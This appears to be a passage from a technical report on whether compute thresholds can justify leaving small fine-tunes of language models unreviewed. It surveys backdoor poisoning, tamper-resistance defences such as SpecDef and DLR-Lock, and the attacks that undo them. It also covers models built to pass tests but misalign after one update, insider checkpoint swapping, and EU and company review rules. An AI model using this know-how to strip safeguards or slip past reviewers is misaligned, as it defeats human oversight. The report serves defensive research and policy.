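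A run's total compute therefore indicates very little about whether it adds a backdoor, because a fine-tune below T can include as many poisoned examples as one a hundred times larger. A quick safety evaluation would catch most accidental damage to refusals, but it is unlikely to detect a backdoor, because the poisoned models still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent.

Poisoning also blurs the distinction between honest users and attackers. An honest employee could fine-tune a model on data that a contractor has poisoned. Souly and colleagues mention contractors as a possible route, though they say researchers have studied its feasibility less than that of poisoning the public web.

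In their experiments, the pretraining backdoors produced only gibberish or a switch from English to German, neither of which is dangerous in itself, and more complex behaviours may need more data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training. Such training might remove them, but that possibility is less reassuring for a fine-tune that skips review, because it may be the last training the model gets before release.

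### Making honesty and goals durable

Tamper-resistant training would cover more of these changes if it could protect a model's honesty and goals as well as its refusals. Filtering does little to prevent these changes, so good conduct has to come from training.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI made the closest attempt. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, they devoted 5% of a model's reinforcement-learning data to conversations in which the model was rewarded for 15 traits, including honesty, openness to correction and avoidance of unnecessary risk. They then fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice. For comparison, they fine-tuned a version that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning in the same way. The table shows how far each score fell.

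| Evaluation | Fall without trait training | Fall with trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give bad medical advice, so the trait training did little to prevent the harmful behavior in the fine-tuning data. It seems to have done much more to stop the harm from spreading to other subjects. However, the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that a large amount of ordinary reinforcement learning might have had a similar effect and call the evidence preliminary. An attacker could also train directly on dishonest answers across many subjects, which would be a harder test than bad medical advice.

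In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took on the narrower task of removing a known bad behaviour so that it does not come back. They first trained models to misbehave. Some learned to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to the wrong answer, and others became broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Their method, PEARL, takes the opening of an answer from the misbehaving model, has the model under repair continue it, and rewards that model for returning to good conduct partway through.

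In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, PEARL cut the rate of cheating from 70.3% to 2.0%, while ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers cut it to 5.9%. He and colleagues then fine-tuned the repaired models again, either on the data that had caused the misbehaviour or on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. In most settings, less of the bad behaviour returned with PEARL than with the other methods. The exception was the cheating version of the smaller Qwen3-4B, where the repair from ordinary fine-tuning held up better after further training on a large amount of cheating data. PEARL also needs examples of the bad behaviour, so it cannot protect against behaviour that no one has seen.

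Good conduct may last longer if a model learns it early. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a finding by Ji and colleagues that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in fine-tuning, but that behaviour learned in pretraining is far more robust. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that the benefits of teaching good conduct in pretraining survived later training on harmless tasks, but that test involved no attacker. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) found that fine-tuning can make a model less honest about what it does not know while leaving its self-knowledge intact. Its method repairs this damage rather than preventing it, by resetting the units that govern how the model expresses ignorance to their earlier values.

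### Starting from a different checkpoint

The next problem follows from the definition of L(H) alone. So far, L(H) has meant the compute an attacker needs when starting from the protected model, but an insider may be able to start from a different one. Developers normally keep earlier checkpoints, and any model hardened after training has a predecessor without that protection. In TAR's case, the predecessor is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which anyone can download.

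The insider could remove the predecessor's refusals with about 10¹⁵ FLOP and submit the result as a small change to the reviewed model. The compute log would be accurate, and only the stated starting point would be false. Let S be the set of checkpoints that the insider can obtain, and L(H, θ) the least attack compute when starting from checkpoint θ. The condition for a risk bound then becomes:

> T < L(H, θ) for every θ in S

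Hardening the final model raises L(H, θ) only for that model. If S contains a checkpoint that already has the harmful property, the least attack compute is zero, because the insider only has to swap the files. One such checkpoint is the version of GPT-4o without refusal training that OpenAI keeps for internal evaluations, which Wang and colleagues used in their experiments.

Filtering the training data is better in this respect, because the earlier checkpoints of a filtered run lack the dangerous knowledge too. But O'Brien and colleagues also trained an unfiltered model to measure the effect of filtering, and a company that did the same would have to guard that model as well.

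A threshold therefore needs proof of which checkpoint each change began from. The company could record a cryptographic hash of the reviewed checkpoint, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes. The training system would check the hash before every run, so that employees could not supply the starting weights themselves. An auditor could also repeat the run from the reviewed checkpoint, using the recorded data and random seed, and compare the resulting weights with the submitted ones, allowing for small rounding differences between machines. An exempt run uses at most T FLOP, so repeating it does too. But a company willing to store the data and repeat the training could probably run a safety evaluation on the result.

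Even reliable proof of origin would not help if somebody had tampered with the checkpoint before the review. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, proved that no test based only on a model's answers can guarantee good behaviour after a single further training step, even a step on harmless data. The idea behind the proof is fairly simple. Suppose two successive layers of a network multiply their input by the matrices W₁ and then W₂. Take any invertible matrix A, and replace W₁ with A · W₁ and W₂ with W₂ · A⁻¹. The two changes cancel:

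> (W₂ · A⁻¹) · (A · W₁) = W₂ · W₁

The altered network gives the same answer as the original to every input, so no set of questions can distinguish them. But their gradients differ, so the same training step changes the two networks differently. Bakman and colleagues show that, for some choices of A, one step on harmless data makes the altered network give a forbidden answer. The number of forbidden answers a network can hide this way can grow in proportion to its number of hidden units.

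They also built language models that passed standard tests of privacy, refusal and honesty but became severely misaligned after one harmless update. For a model with 8 billion weights, one update on a single 256-token example takes about 10¹³ FLOP, a hundredth of the compute used in the ten-example attack on Llama 2. A compute threshold low enough to include that update would therefore include all fine-tuning.

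Bakman and colleagues made these models deliberately, and their proof does not imply that ordinary training produces them by accident. The risk is that an insider could prepare the checkpoint this way before the March review. Besides questioning the model, reviewers who have the weights can, for instance, fine-tune several copies on ordinary data and test each one. This would probably expose a model that becomes harmful after almost any update, but it could miss one that becomes harmful only after training on data the insider has chosen.

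## Mathematical results on slowing an attacker's training

Experiments cannot establish that T < L(H), but a proof could, by showing that every method in some defined class needs a minimum amount of compute. Rosati and others called for results of this kind, such as a bound on the number of examples needed to undo a defence, in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024).

Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, define the quantity such a proof would have to bound. It is the least processor time, counting failed trials, in which any strategy can reach a given performance. L(H) is similar, but it is measured in FLOP and leaves out failed trials. Sakamoto and colleagues also point out that an attacker can always train an equivalent model from scratch or distil one from the protected model's answers, so no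 defence can raise the minimum above whichever of these takes less processor time. For a large model that ceiling is very high, which leaves plenty of room for a useful lower bound.

The most developed attempt to prove that a defence can slow fine-tuning comes from Rosati and colleagues, in the same 2026 paper that compared ten earlier defences across learning rates. They ended up proving that an attacker who understands the defence can undo the slowdown.

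### Curvature and step size

Each training step uses the gradient to move the weights in a direction that lowers the loss. Curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move. Where curvature is high, the gradient measured at the start of a step soon becomes inaccurate, so a long step can overshoot the minimum and increase the loss.

For a model with one weight x and the loss ½ · L · x², where L is the curvature, the gradient is L · x. A step with learning rate η therefore turns x into (1 − η · L) · x. If η is 1/L, the step lands at the minimum, x = 0. If η is between 1/L and 2/L, the step overshoots the minimum but ends closer to it than it began. If η is above 2/L, every step ends further away, and training diverges. With L = 10,000, that happens at any learning rate above 0.0002.

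High curvature slows training when other directions are flatter, but not by itself, since one well-chosen step solves this example. If we add a second weight y with a curvature of 1, the learning rate still has to suit x, so it stays at 1/L, and each step removes only 1/L of the remaining distance in y. Reducing y to 1% of its starting value takes 44 steps if L is 10 and about 46,000 if L is 10,000.

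A real model has billions of such directions. Its smoothness constant, also written L but unrelated to L(H), is the most the gradient can change per unit of movement in the weights. It is at least as large as the curvature in any direction.

### How the number of steps grows

Rosati and colleagues use two standard results on iteration complexity, the number of steps a training method takes to get within a given tolerance of its target:

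> Gradient descent: steps = (L · d / ε)²
>
> Nesterov's method: steps = √(2 · L · d² / ε) − 1

Here d is the distance from the starting weights to the target weights. The tolerance ε is the size of the remaining gradient in the first formula and the remaining excess loss in the second. Nesterov's method carries over part of the previous step as momentum, and its formula assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl. With d = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give:

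| Smoothness constant L | Gradient descent | Nesterov's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 steps | 4 steps |
| 100 | 1 million steps | 44 steps |
| 10,000 | 10 billion steps | 447 steps |

These are not minimums, although the paper calls them lower bounds. In an appendix, the team derives each formula from a guarantee that the error after a given number of steps is at most a certain size. This proves that the stated number of steps is enough, but not that fewer would fail. If the formulas did give minimums, a developer could raise L until an attack took more than T.

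No method that uses only gradients can beat Nesterov's rate on every smooth, convex loss. This sets a lower limit on the number of training steps, but only for the hardest loss in that class. The loss an attacker faces on a particular model isn't convex, and it could be much easier to minimize.

The formulas still show what a developer could change. One option is to trap the attacker's training in a bad local minimum, but Rosati and colleagues cite evidence that these are rare in large networks and impractical to find. Another is to increase d, which they also reject because a pretrained model usually starts close to the weights that a new task needs. The remaining option is to change L.

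### SpecDef

The largest singular value of a matrix is the most that the matrix can multiply a vector's length by. Rosati and colleagues prove that a network's highest curvature is at least the largest singular value of one of its weight matrices, multiplied by factors that depend on the surrounding layers. Unless those factors are close to zero, a developer can raise the curvature by raising that singular value.

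Their method, SpecDef (spectral deformation), multiplies the largest singular values of a few matrices by a factor α and adds a layer next to each matrix to cancel the effect. Bakman and colleagues used the same kind of cancellation to hide misbehaviour. SpecDef keeps the outputs the same but raises the curvature, so an attacker has to choose between a learning rate that makes training diverge and one so low that the updates have practically no effect. It needs no training and took under 15 seconds to apply to ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B. Even with α at one billion, scores on general tests changed by at most one percentage point.

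The team applied SpecDef to five randomly chosen layers of Llama-3.1-8B and attacked the model with three random seeds per setting. A run stopped if it reached its 60% target, the same as in the team's comparison of earlier defences, or if it broke the model, meaning that the error on ordinary text doubled. The table gives the average number of steps before a run stopped and the average final score, at the lowest learning rate tested for each attack.

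| Attack | No SpecDef | α = 1,000 | α = 10,000 | α = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, relearning biology | 120 steps, 62% | 176 steps, 42%, some runs broke | 13 steps, 20%, all broke | 10 steps, 22%, all broke |
| Llama-3.1-8B, removing refusals | 293 steps, 62% | 33 steps, 67%, some runs broke | 13 steps, 62%, some runs broke | 10 steps, 4%, all broke |
| GPT-OSS-20B, LoRA attack | 580 steps, 61% | 16 steps, 67%, some runs broke | 10 steps, 26%, all broke | not tested |

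With a high enough α, every run at every learning rate broke the model, which none of the ten earlier defences achieved. The team also tried three optimisers that adjust for curvature, and the best of them, Muon, still broke the model at α = 100,000.

The middle columns show that raising α can speed up an attack. With α = 1,000, the attack on Llama's refusals reached a high score in about a ninth of the steps, and the attack on GPT-OSS-20B in less than a thirtieth, though at least one run in each group damaged the model. Rosati and colleagues explain that raising the curvature also enlarges the gradients, which speeds up training until the steps become unstable. A developer who chose α badly could therefore reduce L(H).

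The SpecDef team acknowledges that an attacker who notices the added layers can undo the defence by multiplying each one back into its neighbour, which recovers the original matrix. For five layers of an 8-billion-weight model, this takes roughly 10¹³ FLOP or less, about as much as one training step on a single short example.

### How an informed attacker restores fast training

A developer might hide the added layers better, so Rosati and colleagues looked for an attack that doesn't depend on finding them. Their limiting theorem shows that if a network has n weight matrices whose largest singular value is M, an attacker can reduce this value to the k-th root of M by adding at most (k − 1) · n layers, without changing the network's outputs.

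The idea is that stretching factors multiply. One matrix that lengthens a vector 10,000 times does the same job as two in a row that each lengthen it 100 times, or four that each lengthen it 10 times. For a network with 30 matrices and M = 10,000:

| k | Layers added | Largest singular value afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 90 | 10 |

If curvature fell in the same proportion, k = 4 would let the attacker use a learning rate a thousand times higher. If the developer responds by raising M from 10,000 to 100 million, the attacker needs k = 8 to get back to 10, which means adding 210 layers instead of 90. This 10,000-fold increase in M only roughly doubles the size of the attacker's model.

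The theorem guarantees smaller singular values but not a successful attack, so Rosati and colleagues tested whether training recovers. They first applied SpecDef to one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and tried to restore the model's knowledge of biology at a fixed learning rate. The table shows how many steps it took to pass 60%.

| Layers the attacker added | No SpecDef | α = 100,000 | α = 1 million | α = 1 billion |
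|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | broke | broke | broke |
| 1 | 80 | 130 | broke | broke |
| 2 | 30 | 80 | 100 | broke |
| 3 | 80 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The pattern fits the theorem well. Training worked whenever the root of α was about 320 or lower and failed whenever it was 1,000 or higher. Adding three layers undid a multiplier of one billion and required little extra compute for a model this large.

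Protecting every layer makes the defence even harder to undo. Rosati and colleagues tested this on SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a model with 360 million weights whose safeguard normally disappears within ten fine-tuning steps. The layers SpecDef adds increased it to 876 million weights. They report that to undo multipliers of 100,000, one million and ten million, the attacker had to enlarge the protected model by factors of about four, six and ten, respectively. However, their weight count for the last case, 4.99 billion, implies a factor nearer six. The attacker's model grew faster than the theorem alone suggests because moderate singular values in many successive layers multiply together and can still make training unstable.

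The largest of these models has about 14 times as many weights as the original, so each training step takes roughly 14 times as many FLOP. But each step took only 7.5 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for the protected model before the attacker enlarged it.

### Which defences the theorem covers

The theorem applies to defences that slow training by raising curvature. Rosati and colleagues also prove that, in standard networks, changing the weight matrices is the only way to raise curvature without limit. The proof assumes inputs of limited size and activation functions (the simple non-linear operations between matrices) that do not greatly magnify their inputs. They argue that transformers, the design behind current language models, meet similar conditions. The attacker has to know or guess that the developer has manipulated the curvature.

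In the main text, Rosati and colleagues conclude that any defence that works by lengthening training is open to this attack, which goes further than their evidence. When they measured the weight matrices of models protected by TAR, RepNoise and other earlier methods, the singular values were about the same as in an ordinary model. Those defences do not raise curvature through the weights, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The researchers suspect that these defences instead make the loss unusually flat in the directions that a harmful fine-tune has to follow.

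If so, an attacker would want to increase the curvature a little. The team tested this by applying SpecDef as an attack, with α = 10, to 20 layers of each protected model. At the learning rate used, RepNoise had lasted 510 steps but now failed after about 26, and RMU went from 510 steps to about 23. TAR gave mixed results, with an average final accuracy of 51% and at least one broken run. Ordinary Llama-3-8B also became faster to train, from 100 steps to 20, but the protected models lost far more of their resistance. These experiments cover particular models and don't prove anything about the whole class.

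The theorem also doesn't cover models that never learned the dangerous material. For them, the distance d, which the proof strategy skips over, may not be small, because the weights that hold the missing knowledge could be far from the starting point. But the team found a better attack here too. At a learning rate where the Deep Ignorance model had withstood 510 steps, they averaged each update over 160 examples, and accuracy passed 60% in about 200 steps. At 256 tokens per example, that is about 8 million tokens and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly a fortieth of what the developers used in their unsuccessful attack. So the minimum amount of data needed to reach this test score, if there is one, is at most about 8 million tokens.

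### Whether a linear cost could be a small bound

The theorem gives the number of added layers that suffice for the attack, so it is one more upper limit on L(H) and doesn't support even a modest threshold, although the compute the attack needs grows in proportion to model size. Rosati and colleagues think attacks that need less compute are unlikely, because simple rescaling and rounding of the weights both ruined the model when they tried them. That is a reasonable argument but not a proof, and merging SpecDef's layers back together already takes far less compute.

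Suppose someone proved that tamper resistance makes every attack take at least ten times as much compute. Removing refusals from a small ordinary model takes at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP, so the proven minimum for a tamper-resistant version could be no higher than about 10¹⁶ FLOP. The employee's fine-tune on customer-service conversations takes about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is above that minimum, so it would still need a review.

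SpecDef slows all fine-tuning, not just the harmful kind. If a defence multiplies the compute for both by ten, the employee's run takes 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and is still 70 times as large as the attack, so raising T by the same factor does not help. A change threshold becomes useful only if harmful fine-tuning becomes harder relative to ordinary fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues suggest that future versions could confine the effect to particular kinds of data, but they have not shown how.

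The developer could instead let employees fine-tune an unprotected copy and apply SpecDef afterwards, but then the insider would also have access to the unprotected copy.

For security against determined attackers, Rosati and colleagues look instead to encryption and to hardware that can verify what software it is running.

### Reversion towards pretraining

A different theory tries to explain why safety training is so easy to undo. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats a language model as a compression program. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to store it, so if that number rises, the model has partly forgotten the text.

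Their theorem compares two data sets, a large one for pretraining and a small one for safety training, when a third, still smaller set is added. If the pretraining set is r times as large as the safety set, then, up to a constant factor:

> rate of forgetting the safety data ≈ r × rate of forgetting the pretraining data

With two trillion tokens of pretraining and 200 million of safety training, r is 10,000. Ji and colleagues compare the two data sets to springs joined end to end, where a larger data set corresponds to a stiffer spring. The same pull stretches the weaker spring further. They call the tendency to return to pretrained behaviour elasticity.

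The theory fits the finding that even harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals, because the third data set does not have to be harmful. But the theorem describes an idealised compressor. Ji and colleagues assume that text consists of only two symbols, that a model of a given size perfectly captures all sequences up to some length, and that the probabilities in each data set follow a particular heavy-tailed distribution. The compressor also handles all three data sets together, whereas a real model is trained on them one after another. The theorem does not include learning rates or training steps.

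So the theorem gives a ratio between two rates of forgetting but no minimum compute for either. If anything, it weakens the case for a compute threshold. In experiments, Ji and colleagues found that elasticity increased with model size and the amount of pretraining data. They also found that models with more safety training returned faster to their earlier behaviour when fine-tuned in the opposite direction. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adds that examples differ in how strongly they cause this reversion, and that those that conflict most with the model's current predictions have the most effect. A count of tokens or FLOP cannot capture this difference.

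### Architectural locks

Sakamoto and colleagues at Apple think that defences like SpecDef face a dilemma. If the developer changes the weights using a known mathematical symmetry, an informed attacker can reverse the change. If the developer searches for weights that resist training, the search itself relies on training. They illustrated the second problem by trying to give a tiny image classifier high curvature without changing its outputs. None of their runs succeeded, although a simple symmetry shows that such weights exist. The test is too small to establish whether the same problem holds for language models, but it suggests why the trained defences left the singular values almost unchanged.

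Their alternative, DLR-Lock, increases the number of intermediate results that a computer has to store or recalculate during training. A computer that only runs the model can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them. Training also works backwards through the layers to find the gradients, so it needs those results again. DLR-Lock replaces each of the model's large feed-forward blocks with a chain of about 140 to 150 thin layers. The chain does nearly the same job with about the same number of weights, but produces far more intermediate results.

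Sakamoto and colleagues prove that the processor time for ordinary fine-tuning then rises at least in proportion to d/r, where d is now the width of the model's activations and r the width of the thin layers. With d = 1,024 and r = 32, the ratio is 32. The proof assumes that the attacker stores everything, that fine-tuning takes as many tokens and FLOP as before, and that processors work faster when more examples fit in memory. Because the number of FLOP stays the same, the result doesn't strengthen a rule that counts FLOP, even though the attacker may have to wait much longer.

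An attacker can save memory by recalculating the intermediate results, which raises the compute from about six operations per weight per token to about eight. In tests on Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, the locked model also learned less from each token. The unlocked model matched the locked model's best result on ordinary text with 4.8 times fewer tokens. With both effects combined, the locked model needed 6.4 times as many FLOP to reach that result, and it never reached the unlocked model's best result. Locking also reduced accuracy on MMLU from 40.3% to 36.8%.

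The researchers call 6.4 a floor, but it comes from one small model and four learning rates, so another attack could do better. They considered converting the chains back into ordinary blocks, which takes about as much compute as the locking did. By the usual rule of thumb, the second phase of locking alone took about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is far more than a small harmful fine-tune needs, but one attacker could do the conversion once and share the result. DLR-Lock also makes harmless fine-tuning more resource-intensive by design, so it does no more than SpecDef to help a change threshold separate harmful fine-tuning from harmless fine-tuning.

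Other locks depend on a secret or on an untested assumption. In *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026), the developer pretrains only a secret subset of the weights, then publishes all of them without revealing which ones were trained. The paper's theory shows that an attacker who updates every weight introduces disturbances that make training unstable. The theory sets no minimum on the compute an attacker needs and does not cover an insider who has the secret. Sakamoto and colleagues add that statistics of the weights might reveal the subset, and that the published models scored near chance on some tests, so it is hard to tell whether the method preserves their abilities.

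*Gradient Immunity* (2026) describes a component that blocks harmful training, assuming attackers cannot simply detach it. Its developers have tried merging the component into the rest of the model to make removal harder, but describe this as a preliminary feasibility check.

### Certificates for small changes

Cryptography can prove that a change to a model was small, which is more directly useful to an auditor. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) introduces proofs that show, without revealing the weights, that the difference between two sets of weights is within a declared limit. The limit can apply to the overall size of the difference, the number of weights that changed, or the rank of the change, which is low in LoRA fine-tuning. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, one proof covering 73 blocks of weights took about six minutes to produce and 10.5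 milliseconds to check.

This would address the earlier problem of an insider who starts from a different checkpoint. The proof compares the submitted model with the reviewed one, so a false entry in the compute log would not help the insider if the substituted weights differ from the reviewed weights by more than the limit.

What the change does to the model's behaviour is another matter. If C is the most by which the outputs can move per unit of movement in the weights, then a change of size ε satisfies:

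> change in the outputs ≤ C · ε

This is a form of certified robustness. Unlike a failed attack, it covers every change within the limit, regardless of how the attacker found it or how much compute they used. A developer who could show that C · ε is too small to turn a refusal into compliance would have a bound on risk, expressed as a distance instead of in FLOP. But C describes the worst case over a deep network, so it can be very large. If C is 10,000 and ε is 0.01, the outputs may move by up to 100, which rules out almost nothing. The researchers call the bound potentially conservative and say that their method constrains how the weights change, not how the model behaves. A limit on rank does not help either, because attackers have repeatedly removed safeguards with LoRA. The ten-example attack on Llama 2 took only five training steps, so it probably moved the weights very little.

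## Attack compute compared with the thresholds in use

The European Union and several AI companies have used compute thresholds to decide when a modified model needs new attention. Known attacks use far less compute than any of these thresholds, often thousands of times less. This is a flaw only if someone treats a threshold as proof that smaller changes are safe, and the existing rules mostly serve other purposes.

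### Counting the operations in an attack

The compute estimates so far come from one formula:

> FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter, or weight, for each token. Processing the token takes about two, because each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the layers takes about four more, two to trace the error back to the previous layer and two to work out how to change the weight.

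This gives about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for O'Brien and colleagues' attack on their own model, Deep Ignorance, which has 6.86 billion weights and was fine-tuned on 305 million tokens. That token count appears to cover both passes over the papers. Each step used 16 passages of 2,048 tokens, so 305 million tokens take about 9,300 steps, close to the 10,000 they report. If the count covered only one pass, the attack would have taken more than 18,000 steps.

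Pretraining used 550 billion tokens. The number of weights is the same in both cases, so we can compare compute by comparing tokens. The attack used about 0.055% of the pretraining compute, so one-third of the pretraining compute would be enough for about 600 such attacks.

The formula is only approximate, which matters for runs close to a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues found that their pretraining took about 8.3 operations per weight per token, mainly because their software saved memory by recalculating intermediate results. By that count pretraining took 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, while the formula gives 2.3 × 10²². LoRA needs only about four operations, because it doesn't compute changes to the frozen weights. In reinforcement learning the model also generates answers, and the formula omits that work unless someone adds it. A threshold therefore needs a counting method. An annex to the European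 Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models (2025) gives two, one based on the hardware and one on the model's architecture.

In the larger TAR re-tests by Qi and colleagues, each step used 64 examples, but the length of the examples is uncertain. One run would have taken 7.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at 256 tokens per example, and eight times as much at 2,048. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so either figure is less than a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute.

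Attackers may need several attempts, so the next table allows for 40, the number Hossain and colleagues gave each attack in TamperBench. All figures except those in the last column are in FLOP.

| Attack | One attempt | 40 attempts | One-third of pretraining | Attempts that fit into one-third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful examples, Llama-2-7b-Chat | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 2.8 × 10²² | 28 million |
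| TAR re-test, 64 examples of 256 tokens per step | 7.9 × 10¹⁷ | 3.1 × 10¹⁹ | 2.4 × 10²³ | 300,000 |
| Deep Ignorance, developers' attack (model still resistant) | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 5.0 × 10²⁰ | 7.5 × 10²¹ | 600 |
| Deep Ignorance, later attack by Rosati and colleagues (reached 60% on WMDP) | 3.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 7.5 × 10²¹ | 22,000 |

Attack compute stays below the threshold of one-third of pretraining compute even when it includes the search for good settings. A full search across TamperBench's nine kinds of attack takes 360 trials per model. Even if every trial were as long as the developers' attack on Deep Ignorance, the total would be 4.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 60% of the threshold for that model.

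### The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, the companies that place such models on the market. A company that modifies somebody else's model can also become a provider, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute.

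If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk (the Act's category for the models that could do the most widespread harm) and a third of 10²³ FLOP for the rest, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The lower threshold is 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, more than 60 times the largest entry for 40 attempts in the table. The comparison with Deep Ignorance is only an illustration, because the guidelines use 10²³ FLOP as an indicative minimum for a general-purpose model and Deep Ignorance took about a third of that.

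The Commission wanted to spare small businesses paperwork. A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that many European companies adapt existing models, and that those making a small modification should not be unduly burdened. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a modifier that crosses the threshold must supply documentation, a summary of training data and a copyright policy, all limited to the modification. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier also takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission.

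One-third is a reasonable threshold for dividing duties like these, because a company that did a large part of the training can describe it well, while one that fine-tuned on a few thousand examples has little to add to the original documentation. But the Commission did not choose the figure by testing what smaller modifications can do. Someone who removes a model's refusals with 10¹⁵ FLOP does not become a provider by this measure, even though the modified model may be harmful.

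The legal test is also broader than the compute threshold. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that a modifier may become a provider by making a "significant change" to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and that one-third of the compute is an indicative criterion for such a change. This seems to allow a small but dangerous modification to count as significant, but a company that relied only on the compute figure would have no reason to check for one.

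The one-third rule doesn't apply to the employee with the customer-service data. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm briefing, explains that the threshold is only for downstream companies. Anything the original provider does to its own model, including fine-tuning, is part of that model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. So a developer can't cite the rule as a reason to leave its own fine-tunes unreviewed.

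### Company policies

The company policies come closer to the change threshold defined at the start, because they concern a developer's reviews of its own models. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing training or delaying release whenever its ability to build stronger models outpaced its safety procedures. To notice this in time, Anthropic promised to evaluate its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to track improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. Effective compute is compute adjusted for better training methods. If a new method gets the same result from half the operations, effective compute doubles for the same number of operations.

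OpenAI's December 2023 framework set the multiple at two. In its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised these documents.

A fine-tune with 0.055% of the pretraining compute falls far short of a doubling in compute, let alone a fourfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind instead covered fine-tuning through regular full evaluations, which were meant to be no more than about three months apart. This requires only that a small change can wait for the next full evaluation, which is a much weaker claim than that small changes are safe, and easier to defend.

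Anthropic later allowed more time. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a 2024 revision under which the company would routinely check whether six months had passed, or effective compute had grown more than fourfold, since its last comprehensive assessment. If so, it would carry out a new one. The post criticizes "routinely" as vague and argues that a firm commitment to an assessment every six months would be better. Version 2.2 of the policy, published in May 2025, still had separate preliminary and comprehensive assessments.

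The 2026 policy instead requires Anthropic to publish a discussion of the risks when a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in its previous Risk Report, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a set of online notes on version 3.0. Anthropic plans to put its Risk Reports online with some redactions and aims to have independent outsiders review them. It last updated the policy in May 2026, according to its website.

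| Rule | Trigger | When a 10¹⁵ FLOP fine-tune would get attention |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, 2025 | Modifier uses over one-third of original compute | Not on the basis of size |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Fourfold effective compute, or three months | At the next scheduled evaluation |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Over fourfold effective compute, or six months | At the next comprehensive assessment |
| Anthropic, 2026 | New model significantly more capable | Only if it makes the model much more capable |

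Capability is more relevant to a safety review than compute, but someone at the company has to judge what counts as significant, and an outsider can't check that judgement the way an auditor can check a training log. A capability trigger can also miss a fine-tune that removes refusals, because this makes the model more willing to help with a crime but no more capable. The model could go from harmless to dangerous with no change in its capability scores. The trigger would catch a fine-tune that restored missing biological knowledge, but only if someone ran the biology tests on the new version.

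The older policies' idea of a buffer below the dangerous level is worth keeping. *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, another LessWrong post, tentatively interprets one of the company's warning levels as such a buffer, set at least six times lower in effective compute than the dangerous level. If models are evaluated at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a sixfold buffer would prevent a model from going from below the warning level to the dangerous level between two evaluations. This works if danger grows fairly smoothly with compute, but in fine-tuning it doesn't grow that way, since ten examples can be enough to undo a model's refusals.

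### What attacks cost in dollars

Outsiders who attack a downloaded model have to pay for the compute, so the price matters more to them than the number of operations. The attack on Deep Ignorance, the most durable safeguard that any developer had reported, took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. At $3 to $6 per processor-hour, that is $100 to $200, which almost anyone with a motive could afford.

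The price also falls over time. Suppose a developer wants the removal of a safeguard to cost more than $10,000 for the first three years after release. If the price falls by a factor of g each year, removal has to cost at least this much today:

> $10,000 × g³

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that computing performance per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of model performance to about a third each year. Together, these make the price of reaching that level fall by a factor of about 4.2 a year.

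| What gets better | Yearly fall in price | Price needed today |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware only | 1.4 times | $27,000 |
| Algorithms only | 3 times | $270,000 |
| Both | 4.2 times | $741,000 |

If removing the Deep Ignorance safeguard costs $200, a developer would need one between about 140 and 3,700 times as expensive to remove.

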